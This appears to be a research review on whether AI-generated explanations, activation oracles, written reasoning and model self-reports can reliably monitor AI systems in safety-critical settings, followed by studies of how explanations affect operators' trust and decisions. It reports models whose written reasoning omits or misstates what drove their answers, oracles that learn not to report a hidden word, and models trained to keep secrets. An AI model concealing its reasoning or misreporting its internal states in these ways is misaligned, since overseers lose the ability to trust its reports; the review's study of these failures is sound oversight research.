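For the last 50 rounds of training, Bazzani and Mossing had an AI judge reward claims it could verify and penalise false ones, which made the claims substantially more accurate. When they did this throughout training, the texts became vague. For example, the description of a list of indie and psychedelic music became "Music listing involving release or artist context". They also told the judge to ignore anything it couldn't check, including claims about the model's inner state, so this method improves what the autoencoder reports about the input but not its claims about the model's computation.

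Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. Ordinary training rewards a text only for improving the best single guess at the activation, so some useful information goes unrewarded. For example, if the activation could point north, south, east or west and the text rules out north and south, the best guess does not improve, because the average of east and west is zero, the same as the average of all four. Their version adds noise to the activation and trains the reconstructor to remove it with the help of the text, a task in which knowing that north is impossible does help. The change slowed the growth of unsupported claims while keeping most of the gain in information, but they acknowledge that it can still reward unsupported wording.

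Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, proposes a more drastic change called decodability supervision. Dingeto first changed individual claims in a released autoencoder's texts and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. It got detectably worse for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims, which is a lower bound because the test often misses claims that do matter. In small artificial settings where the truth was fully known, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes in all five standard runs. The reconstructor relied on particular wording even though it was false, much like the swap of "fog" and "glare".

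The remedy is to train the monitored model itself so that its explanations can be checked. Developers choose in advance what they want to check, such as whether certain words occurred in the input, and add small predictors during training that push the model to keep this information easy to read from its activations. They then train a fresh probe and compare the verbalizer's claims with the probe's output. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, the probe's scores separated true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training. When Dingeto edited the texts to hide false claims from the reconstruction score, the probe's AUROC was still 0.95, while that of a probe on an ordinary model fell to 0.51, about chance.

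This method addresses the problem of unchecked claims, because the probe reads the activation without going through the text. It doesn't answer Šekrst and Geld, because no probe can show that the model used the information the probe reads, and Dingeto explicitly leaves the model's later computation out of the definition of faithfulness. In a landing system, the method might confirm "runway markings detected" but not "position calculated from the runway markings". It also requires control over the model's training, which a hospital or airline that buys a finished product doesn't have.

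The proposed remedy for activation oracles is a trustworthy confidence figure. Torrielli and colleagues tested four oracles on models trained to keep a word secret, and the oracles named the word correctly in 17% to 65% of cases. The confidence figures that the oracles stated when asked were uninformative. In one pair of examples where the secret word was "blue", the oracle reported 100% for both a right and a wrong answer. Asking the same question twenty times and counting how often the most common answer came up gave 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. If the auditor could list the 20 possible words in advance, having the oracle score each of them worked best.

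A system could use such a figure to withhold doubtful explanations. But Torrielli and colleagues measured confidence in a word whose identity they knew. A well-calibrated 75% means that the oracle identifies the right word three times out of four. It does not measure how the word affected the model's behaviour. Calibrating confidence in an explanation such as "the model ignored the sensor because of the hint" would require a set of cases with known causes, which are hard to get outside tests where researchers plant the cause.

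Comparing an oracle's repeated answers also can't reveal a blind spot that affects all of them. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on activations from models that were hiding a particular word, expecting this to make the oracles better at finding it. In the clearest case, an ordinary oracle named the hidden word 94% of the time, an oracle trained on a model with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and the oracle trained on the model hiding that word named it only 35% of the time. A probe could still find the word inside this last oracle, which had apparently learned not to report it. An engineer who adapts an oracle to one system could therefore make it worse at finding what that system hides.

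### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an operator could treat this as an explanation that needs no extra tool. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) used planted hints to test whether this reasoning reveals what influenced the answer. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. By late 2026, Karvonen and colleagues had also found cases in realistic prompts where the written reasoning left out or misstated what had driven the answer. Developers may be able to reduce the problem, since Denamganaï cites work by Anwar and others showing that further training can make a model's reasoning more useful to a monitor. Written reasoning also has an advantage over an autoencoder's text, because the model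 produces it before the answer and so it can influence the answer. An operator can reasonably follow up a shortcut that the reasoning mentions, but the model may have taken a shortcut even when the reasoning mentions none.

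## Can a model reliably report its own abnormal states?

An operator could ask a language model whether anything is wrong with it. This would be the simplest monitor to run, since it needs neither a second model nor access to the activations. In recent experiments, some models detected changes to their own activations some of the time, but they were much worse at identifying what had changed. "Detected" here means only that the model's answer depended on whether the change had taken place, which implies nothing about consciousness.

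### What counts as an introspective report?

Language models learn from human writing, so they can produce a sentence like "something feels off" without any basis for it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria for a genuine report:

1. Accuracy: the report is true.
2. Grounding: the report depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would have produced a different report. A model that calls itself a neural network is right, but only because its developers trained it to say so.
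3. Internality: the influence doesn't pass through the model's own output. A model that rereads its last few answers and concludes that it has malfunctioned is only doing what any reader could do.
4. Metacognitive representation: the model represents the fact that it is in this state before it reports it. Suppose a researcher stimulates neurons that push a model towards the word "love" and asks what it is thinking about. It may start with "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and then add "love" because of the push, without having registered the push at all.

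Any useful alarm has to be accurate and grounded. Internality affects its timing, because a model that has to read its own faulty output first will often raise the alarm too late. Lindsey has only indirect evidence for metacognitive representation, which comes from asking whether the model notices an unexpected thought. The model can't answer that question just by saying the word for that thought.

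### Inserting a thought

Lindsey's main experiment creates an abnormal state on purpose, so that the right answer is known:

1. Pick a word, such as "bread". Record the model's activations just before it answers "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average activations for the same request with other words. The difference, v, is a pattern that represents bread.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so in some trials.
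3. Add the pattern at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the answer: h′ = h + αv, where h is the normal activation and α is the strength.
4. Ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
5. Count a success only if the answer is coherent, says yes, names the concept, and reports the detection before mentioning the word. A model that has already written "bread" could work out the rest from its own text.
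6. Ask the same question in untouched runs, where any "yes" is a false alarm.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best among the models Lindsey tested, succeeding in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In some failed trials, the inserted pattern still clearly affected the answer. After Lindsey inserted "ocean", one model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". The inserted patterns didn't make the model say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the successes.

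Two other teams ran similar tests on open models. Lederman and Mahowald (*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, 2026) inserted 821 concepts into two of the largest. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (*Latent Introspection*, 2026) tested a smaller model with and without a document arguing that AI introspection is possible.

| Model | Study | Noticed the insertion | Noticed and named it | False alarms |
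|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Lindsey | – | About 20% | 0 in 100 |
| Qwen3-235B, best layer | Lederman and Mahowald | 54% | 14% | 0 in 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer | Lederman and Mahowald | 32% | 13% | 0 in 50 |
| Qwen 32B, plain prompt | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | 0.3% | – | – |
| Qwen 32B, with the document | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | 39.9% | – | 0.6 points higher than with the plain prompt |

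The low false-alarm figures come from few runs. Zero false alarms in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and zero in 30 with almost 10%. Most of the detection rates are for the layer that gave the best result, so they overstate how well a model would detect a real fault, which could occur at any layer. At its worst layer, Qwen3-235B detected only 3.6% of insertions.

The wording of the question matters just as much. An operator would normally ask something like "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without first explaining thought injection. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 that question, it answered yes in 20% of runs without an injected concept and 42% of runs with one. Only two of the 50 answers in the runs with an injected concept suggested any awareness of that concept.

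### Noticing without naming

Lederman and Mahowald examined answers in which the models detected an insertion but named the wrong concept. Qwen3-235B gave 4,733 such answers, 75% of which were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21%. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the researchers had inserted. If the models could partly read the inserted pattern, their wrong guesses should have resembled the right answer, such as "cake" for "bread".

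The correct names may not come from reading the pattern either. A pattern for bread makes a model more likely to talk about bread, so the word can turn up in the answer much as "love" did in Lindsey's example. Lederman and Mahowald tested this by stopping the insertion just before Qwen began to answer. Qwen detected about as many insertions as before, but it named the right concept much less often when the insertions were at later layers. Correct names also tended to come later in the answer than wrong ones. With insertions at layer 35, wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words and correct ones after about 43, as if the pattern's effect had to build up before it outweighed "apple".

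Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found contrary evidence. They inserted one of nine concepts into an earlier part of the conversation, and the model's later answers still carried information about which concept had been inserted. With the document in the prompt, the answers carried 1.05 bits of a possible 3.17 (log₂ 9). Lederman and Mahowald reply that an earlier insertion can still make a word more likely without the model recognising that anybody inserted it.

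Even a plain "yes" doesn't always mean that the model detected an insertion. At the layer where Qwen noticed the most insertions, a strong insertion also led it to report the feeling of having hands in 29% of answers, and to say yes 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than for the real question, so the insertion did more than make Qwen agree indiscriminately. But at many other layers, Qwen was as likely to say that a different model had received an insertion as to say that it had received one itself.

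### Dropout and noise

In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) changed activations in ways that have no meaning. Such changes are closer to the effects of faulty memory or a damaged chip than inserting the idea of bread is. Dropout sets each activation to zero with probability p and divides the others by 1 − p, which keeps the average the same. With p = 0.5, the activations (2, 4, 6, 8) might become (4, 0, 0, 16). Gaussian noise adds a random number from a bell curve to each activation.

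The researchers applied one change or the other to a single sentence of the prompt, at every layer, in eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They kept the changes weak enough that the models still got at least 95% of easy questions right. Given two sentences, every model identified the altered one at least about 80% of the time, and most reached 100%.

A second test is closer to a fault alarm because the model, like a deployed system, had no untouched sentence for comparison. It saw one sentence and had to say whether anyone had altered its processing. At the highest strength, most models answered yes at least 96% of the time for noise and at least 66% for dropout. Without any change, no model answered yes more than 12.6% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B did less well than the others. Under noise and dropout, the models still mostly answered no when asked,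 for example, whether an English sentence was in French, so the changes didn't lead them to answer yes to everything.

These are the best detection rates so far for models without special training, and the alarm can come while the model still handles easy questions. But the alarms might not be usable where faults are rare. If one sentence in 100 is disturbed, and a model catches 96% of the disturbed sentences with a false-alarm rate of 12.6%, only about 7% of its alarms would be genuine.

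Naming the disturbance was again much harder. Only two models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B, became more accurate at telling dropout from noise as both grew stronger. Even so, Qwen3-32B was strongly biased toward the word "dropout". At the highest strength, it correctly labelled 99% of dropout cases but only 14.5% of noise cases, or about 57% overall, compared with 50% for guessing. With the two options renamed "masking" and "jitter", it labelled noise correctly up to 87% of the time. An operator who saw only the word "dropout" couldn't tell how much of the answer came from the fault and how much from the model's bias toward that word.

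Most of the models improved when the prompt contained labelled examples of both disturbances, and three exceeded 75% accuracy. Such examples could help with known faults, but engineers can't supply them for a fault they haven't seen.

### Tampering or an odd prompt?

Lindsey's test includes only runs in which the model's activations were altered and runs in which nothing was, so a model could pass by detecting that something was odd without recognizing that its activations had been changed. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) separated the two by adding runs with unaltered activations but a strange prompt, which repeatedly told the model that it was obsessed with a concept.

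When the models could answer only "injected" or "not injected", they often mistook the strange prompt for tampering. Gemma 3 27B never reported tampering in ordinary runs, but it did so in 48.5% of runs with a strange prompt and in only 10.9% of runs with real tampering. Singh and colleagues then gave the models a third option, a manipulated prompt. The table shows Llama 3.1 70B's answers with one of the two wordings they tried.

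| What the researchers did | Model answered "nothing" | Model answered "tampering" | Model answered "manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Changed the activations | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

The model flagged 78% of the runs with changed activations, but its choice between the two causes was close to chance. It also flagged 34% of the runs with no change. These figures come from the layer and strength that gave each model its best results, so if anything they overstate how reliable the models are.

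A simple fault alarm may be good enough if it reacts to anything unusual. To choose a response, though, an operator needs to know what kind of problem it detected. They can discard a strange prompt and carry on, but should take a system out of service if someone has tampered with it.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined a different kind of experiment, in which a model learns from examples to predict labels that researchers computed from its own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well or better, although the task had seemed to require access to the activations. In one case, the labels recorded how strongly a model favored a fact it had learned over a prompt that contradicted it. Llama 3 70B predicted 46% of these labels correctly and the classifier 50%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 48% and 57%. These classifiers were not part of the tampering test, where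 the input can't reveal the answer. But their success means that an apparent self-report may contain no more information than a simpler check on the input would provide.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (September 2026) argue in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* that detecting an internal anomaly can itself be introspection, provided the report meets Lindsey's criteria. They also doubt that the models detect just any anomaly. In their test, a model saw ten labelled words and had to say which word's activations the researchers had changed, or answer "none". When the researchers inserted random patterns as large as the concept patterns, the models reported a change no more often than in unmodified runs.

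This seems to conflict with the results for random noise, possibly because Zou and colleagues changed one word at one layer, while Fornasiere and colleagues changed a whole sentence at every layer. If so, models might miss small, meaningless faults, and many hardware errors would look like that.

### When the model stays silent

The information needed for an alarm can be present in a model's activations without reaching its answer. The benchmark *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, August 2026) altered the activations of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters while they worked on ordinary test questions. None of the models could tell altered runs from untouched ones better than chance. In the largest test, which had 11,216 pairs of runs on two models, the AUROC was about 0.5007 (chance is 0.5). Qwen2.5-7B almost always answered that nothing had changed. Mistral-7B reported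 a change in 95% of altered runs, but also in 89.5% of untouched ones.

Yet a simple probe on the activations identified the altered runs with 96% accuracy for Qwen and 75% for Mistral. Qwen's stated confidence was also lower in altered runs, averaging 0.62 compared with 0.86 in untouched ones, although its answer never varied. Using that confidence to detect altered runs gives an AUROC of 0.65, which is too weak for an alarm.

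Ferrara's result doesn't necessarily contradict the much better one for noise. Ferrara mostly tested smaller or older models and changed one layer at a time. Llama 3.1 8B, the only model scored in both studies, did poorly on the yes-or-no question in both.

Zou and colleagues found a mechanism that could explain such silence. Attention heads move information between words in a language model. In each of their three models, 32 "gate" heads, about 3% to 4% of the total, strongly affected whether the model reported a change. One or two "router" heads in a later layer helped determine which position it named. When the researchers replaced the gate heads' values with those from an unaltered run, the model mostly answered "none", even though the router heads still carried the location. When the gate heads had values from a run with a change at one position and the router heads had values from a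 run with a change at another, the model named the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%. Detecting a change and locating it therefore depend on partly separate components.

These answers were also sensitive to trivial details of the task. Shuffling the digits that labelled the ten words raised Llama 3.1 8B's false-alarm rate from 30% to 87%. On concepts that Zou and colleagues had chosen because they worked well, the models named the right position in 44% to 66% of altered runs, averaged over six ways of labelling the words. The false-alarm rates were 11% for Qwen3-4B, 12% for Gemma 3 12B and 37% for Llama 3.1 8B.

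*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe with the model's own answers during training. Both had to identify which of nine sentences had been altered. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, which is chance. By the end of base training, the model was right 89.6% of the time for changes at the first layer, but only 37.7% for changes six layers later. The probe did better than chance even on a network with random weights, so the location of the change leaves a trace that is very easy to read. A model that learns to report this location may still be unable to report anything subtler about its own computation.

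Developers can train a model to report abnormal states. Ferrara trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B on 400 random patterns. It then correctly classified all 100 altered runs, which used patterns it had never seen, and all 100 unaltered runs. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Rivera and Africa trained models that detected up to 95.5% of inserted concepts and named 71.2%, with no false alarms. These are by far the best results for naming. But the training covered the same kind of change as the test, and an operator needs warnings about faults that the training didn't cover. Newer and larger models may also do better without training. Lindsey's tests predate several generations of Claude, and Ferrara leaves the question open for larger systems.

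### Asking the model in practice

Suppose an assistant in a power plant tells the operator, "Something is wrong with my processing. The pressure readings look corrupted." The first sentence may be worth acting on if engineers have measured the false-alarm rate for that model and that exact question. The second needs separate evidence, because a model that answers "apple" when it can't identify a concept might also name a familiar fault when it can't identify the real one. The assistant should probably report only that something seems wrong and leave the diagnosis to an independent check.

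An answer of "no" deserves even less weight. Qwen2.5-7B repeatedly answered "no" while a probe could read the disturbance from its activations, so a developer who has access to the activations should monitor them directly. All of these experiments also disturbed a working model from outside. A model that mistakes a taxiway for a runway in clear weather may have nothing unusual in its activations, and could truthfully report nothing abnormal.

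## Do explanations improve operators' decisions or only raise their trust?

Even a truthful explanation is useful only if it helps the operator make better decisions. Researchers usually test this by giving people AI advice with and without an explanation. On average, the explanation changes how often they decide correctly very little. In some experiments, it also makes people more willing to agree with the AI when it is wrong, an effect that can be missed if only overall accuracy is measured.

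### A large gain from advice, a small one from explanations

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 classification experiments from 27 articles on explainable AI (XAI). Haag compared people's accuracy, the share of decisions they got right, when they had explained AI advice with their accuracy when they had no AI (about 4,600 participants) and when they had AI advice without an explanation (about 7,700 participants).

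Some tasks are harder than others, so Haag put all the results on a common scale. Apart from a small correction for small samples, the calculation is

standardised gain = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy without) / standard deviation of people's accuracy.

The last column of the table converts this into decisions, assuming a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, which is close to the spread in the drone experiment described below.

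| Explained AI advice compared with | Standardised gain | 95% confidence interval | Extra correct decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | About 6 |
| AI without explanations | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | About 1 |
| The same, leaving out studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 | Just under 1 |

A typical person who gets AI advice with explanations does better than about 70% of people who have no AI, but better than only about 54% of people who get the advice without explanations. If explanations made no difference, the second figure would be 50%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the advice itself.

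The standardised gain from explanations was 0.28 in studies at high risk of bias, such as those that didn't describe how they assigned people to groups, but only 0.05 in those at low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain was no longer statistically significant. The estimate fell only from 0.09 to 0.07, so explanations may still have some effect, but even the top of the interval, 0.15, would mean fewer than two extra correct decisions per 100.

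Haag also found no reliable difference between types of explanation. The gain was 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Haag suggests how well an explanation fits the task matters more than its type. For example, a counterfactual may help someone who is still learning how a system behaves, but a quick yes-or-no decision doesn't require that kind of reasoning.

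### How accuracy can rise while more errors get through

Haag measured accuracy and not trust calibration, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose the AI is right in a share p of cases, and the operator accepts a share a of its right outputs and a share b of its wrong ones. If the operator only has to accept or reject each output, then

operator's accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b).

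An explanation that makes the operator more likely to accept any AI output raises both a, the share of correct outputs accepted, and b, the share of wrong outputs accepted. If both rise by the same amount, the operator's accuracy improves whenever the AI is right more than half the time.

Operators' decisions can become more accurate overall even when explanations lead them to accept more wrong outputs. In a hypothetical example, a landing system gets 20 of 1,000 position estimates wrong. Without explanations, a pilot accepts 95% of the correct estimates and 40% of the wrong ones. With explanations, the pilot accepts 98% of the correct estimates and 70% of the wrong ones. The pilot then makes 966 correct decisions instead of 943, but also accepts 14 wrong estimates instead of 8.

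An experiment therefore has to include wrong advice and report separately what people did with it. The experiment in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* used only correct advice, so it couldn't have revealed over-reliance. Physicians made the most accurate diagnoses when the advice came from an AI and included marks on the X-ray, and those who weren't X-ray specialists benefited most.

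### An experiment with drone alerts

Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, did test people with wrong advice. They built a detector for cyberattacks on drones and asked 57 people to check its alerts after the event. Each person judged the same 20 alerts, six of which the detector had classified wrongly. The researchers chose alerts on which the detector's stated confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right, so that participants couldn't rely on that confidence.

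The study had three equal groups of participants. The first saw only the detector's verdict. The second had a dashboard that showed which features had contributed to the verdict, how each feature generally affects the detector, and what change would have altered the result. They could also change values and see how the verdict changed. The third group could ask a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, about the same material and got answers in ordinary sentences.

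Nguyen and colleagues recorded each participant's decisions before and after using the interface. This let them measure how often participants kept a correct initial decision when the detector was wrong.

| Average share | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that agreed with the detector | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Rightly switched to the detector's verdict | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
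| Rightly kept their own judgement | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Correct final decisions | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Both kinds of explanation raised accuracy, to 0.74 and 0.71. With 19 people in each group, neither score is clearly better than the 0.70 a participant would have got by agreeing with every verdict, since the detector was right on 14 of the 20 alerts. The group without explanations scored lower mainly because its members rejected too many correct verdicts.

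The averages also allow a rough estimate of which verdicts people accepted, if each final decision was simply to accept or reject. Without explanations, they accepted about 10.6 of the 14 correct verdicts and 4.2 of the six wrong ones. With the dashboard, they accepted about 13 correct verdicts and still 4.2 wrong ones. With the conversation, they accepted about 13 correct verdicts and 4.8 wrong ones. On this reading, both kinds of explanation helped people recognise correct verdicts, but the conversation also led them to accept slightly more wrong ones.

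That is a milder result than the fall from 0.57 to 0.11 suggests. The direction of the fall is believable, but its size is uncertain. The measure of rightly keeping one's judgement covers at most six alerts per person, and fewer if the person misjudged some of them at first. The scores are spread almost as widely as a scale from 0 to 1 allows, so most people probably scored close to 0 or 1 based on one or two alerts. The reported test statistic for this measure also looks too large for 57 people, although the drop would probably be significant anyway.

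Little of this showed in participants' ratings. Average trust was nearly the same for the dashboard (4.20) and the conversation (4.23), and people found the conversation slightly more useful (4.10 compared with 3.90). Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers made the advice easier to accept and its uncertainty harder to notice, whereas the dashboard group could see the raw data.

Nguyen and colleagues required the participants, whom they call "operators", to have experience with AI or machine learning, but don't describe them as people who supervise drones for a living. None of the participants had to respond to an attack in progress.

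### How much do explanations raise trust?

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.20 between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it. Differences in explainability therefore account for only about 4% of the differences in trust (0.20 squared).

The correlation of 0.20 with trust is small, but it may be larger than the effect on decisions. In an experiment with two equal groups, it would correspond to a standardised difference of about 0.4, over four times Haag's 0.09 for decisions. This comparison is rough because the two analyses draw on different studies, and many of the trust figures probably don't come from experiments of this kind.

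Results also varied so much between studies that, based on Atf and Lewis's figures, the true correlation in a new study could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.4. Adding explanations may therefore not increase users' trust at all. Atf and Lewis describe a tool that showed residents of a Vienna district their carbon footprints. Users appreciated the detailed account of the calculations, but they trusted the tool largely because they knew that researchers, not a company, had built it.

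*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, a review, includes a survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan in which those who found an AI's results more comprehensible were also more inclined to trust it. Both measures are the physicians' own opinions, and the correlation doesn't show that explanations cause trust, because physicians who already trust a system may also find it easier to understand. Of the seven studies of medical imaging in the review, four found that explanations went with higher trust, two found little or no effect, and one was unclear.

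More importantly, most of these studies measured how much people trusted a system, not whether it deserved their trust. Atf and Lewis cite Rudin and colleagues, who argue that an understandable model may well create distrust, and that it is valuable because it lets users work out whether to trust it.

People's preferences are also a poor guide to which explanations improve decisions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, another review, describes an experiment in which 118 people without medical training used one of three types of explanation. Counterfactuals did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but in Haag's analysis they were the only type with no average gain in accuracy.

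### Doctors and a biased model

The same review reports that 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant, and practice could have contributed to it because the neurosurgeons worked through the three conditions in sequence.

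A heat map might matter more when it shows that the model is using the wrong evidence. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in 2023 with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, as Malcom and Smith describe in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The clinicians read real cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. An AI model gave its own rating, and half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on.

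Some of the models were sound, but the researchers had deliberately trained others to be biased. One of these predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density, so a clinician who understood the heat maps could have discarded the model's advice.

| Model | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
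|---|---|---|
| Sound | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | About −9 points |

Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. The biased models lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. The heat maps failed as a safeguard, because they recovered only 2.3 of those points, which Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reports was not statistically significant.

The heat maps were faithful, in that they pointed to the irrelevant evidence. Jabbour's explanation for the problem is that clinicians have to understand both the picture and what it implies about the model. A highlighted bone on a chest X-ray doesn't make it obvious that the model is relying on the patient's age. A written message such as "this prediction is based mainly on age" might have worked better, but the experiment didn't include one.

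### Radiologists and written reasoning

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested written explanations and got some of the most favourable results. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4, a language model now several generations old. The advice was a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

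| Advice | AI's first diagnosis correct | Gain over no AI | Radiologists who followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Radiologists who saw this reasoning also did 7.2 points better than those who saw only a diagnosis, though the confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 14.2.

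Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise and correct the AI's errors, though their figures only partly support this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning rejected wrong diagnoses far more often than those who saw a list of five diagnoses. But they followed wrong diagnoses about as often as radiologists who had no real explanation. When both the diagnosis and the accompanying text were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis in 30.4% of cases with the reasoning and 30.6% without it.

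Part of the advantage arose because GPT-4 gave correct advice more often when it reasoned step by step. To control for this, the researchers looked only at cases where the AI was equally right or wrong in all three formats. Accuracy was then 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, and the difference was no longer significant. This check also removed the cases where the formats differed most, so it may understate the benefit. In a statistical model that adjusted for whether the advice was correct, the group that saw the step-by-step reasoning still did better.

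Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list of five diagnoses may have done harm in a different way, by looking complete and so making doctors less likely to think of a sixth. A monitor that lists "fog, glare or a dirty lens" as possible causes could have the same effect on a pilot whose problem is none of these.

### Do explanations simply signal competence?

Many of these results could arise because an explanation makes a system seem competent, even to operators who can't check it. Operators often lack the time or knowledge to do so. They would then learn little from the explanation's content but still trust the system more, whether it is right or wrong.

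*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence suggesting that explanations may raise trust without improving decisions. It cites an experiment in which people trusted a system about as much when its explanations were placebos, with no useful information, as when they were genuine. It also cites studies in which explanations from language models made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. The paper is a position paper arguing against explaining opaque models to their users, so its selection of evidence isn't neutral.

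Two of the experiments above add some support. In the drone study, people kept their own correct judgement less often with the conversation than with the dashboard. Both drew on the same evidence, so the difference must come from the presentation, including any mistakes the language model made in summarising. The radiologists followed a correct diagnosis about as often whether its step-by-step explanation was correct (91% of the time) or not (94%).

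Other results don't fit the theory that any explanation makes a system look competent. Step-by-step reasoning didn't lead the radiologists to follow more of the wrong diagnoses than a bare diagnosis did. The biased models' heat maps didn't lower the clinicians' accuracy further, and if anything raised it slightly. Atf and Lewis also found a less consistent correlation between explainability and trust than the theory implies.

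Explanations can also reduce trust. Afroogh and colleagues describe research on chatbots that apologised for a sexist answer. When the apology explained the cause, some people took it as an excuse that blamed the training data. Detailed explanations can also lower trust by alerting users to a system's limits, and a good rationale should sometimes do this.

The evidence suggests that people seldom use the content of an explanation to catch an error. Whether the explanation also makes them more trusting depends on its form, the task and the reader. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) review 35 studies of automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's recommendation over one's own judgement. They conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often aren't enough to improve accuracy or reduce the bias. Both very technical and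 very simple explanations can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. The review included only studies that focused on over-reliance, so it may make explanations look less helpful than they are in general.

### From clinics to cockpits

None of the individual experiments described here tested pilots, air traffic controllers or plant operators, and it is hard to predict how the results would apply to them. A pilot trains repeatedly on the same equipment and often learns soon afterwards whether an alarm was genuine, which should help the pilot judge when to believe one. But Romeo and Conti note that time pressure and mental overload make people rely more on automation, and that this can happen to experienced users too. The radiologists had no time limit, while a pilot on final approach has only seconds to respond to an alarm.

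The clinical experiments also tested a different kind of explanation, in which an AI explained its own recommendation. People who trusted the AI too much followed bad advice. An explanation sentinel explains a warning that the AI may be wrong, so a pilot who trusts the warning too much will discard a good position estimate and go around unnecessarily, which is usually the safer mistake. The drone experiment is closer because its participants judged alarms, but those alarms were about attacks on the drone, not failures of an AI model.

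Over-trust in a monitor becomes more dangerous when no alarm sounds. Romeo and Conti distinguish errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system didn't alert them. A sentinel gives reasons only when it raises an alarm. A pilot who has come to trust it because its reasons are clear may assume that no alarm means the displayed position is correct, even when the landing aid is lined up on a taxiway in clear weather.

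## What helps operators rely on a monitor only when it is right?

Operators use a monitor better when it raises few false alarms and tells them how dependable the system is in the current case. Making them judge the case themselves before they see the AI's advice also helps, though people tend to like this less. The evidence is narrow, and only one of the experiments below tested pilots.

### Most alarms are false when faults are rare

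In the earlier landing example, one image in 50 was wrong and about 27% of the alarms were real. Now suppose that only one output in 1,000 is faulty, or 100 out of 100,000. A monitor with the same 90% catch rate and 5% false-alarm rate raises 90 real alarms and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. In general,

share of alarms that are real = rp / [rp + f(1 − p)],

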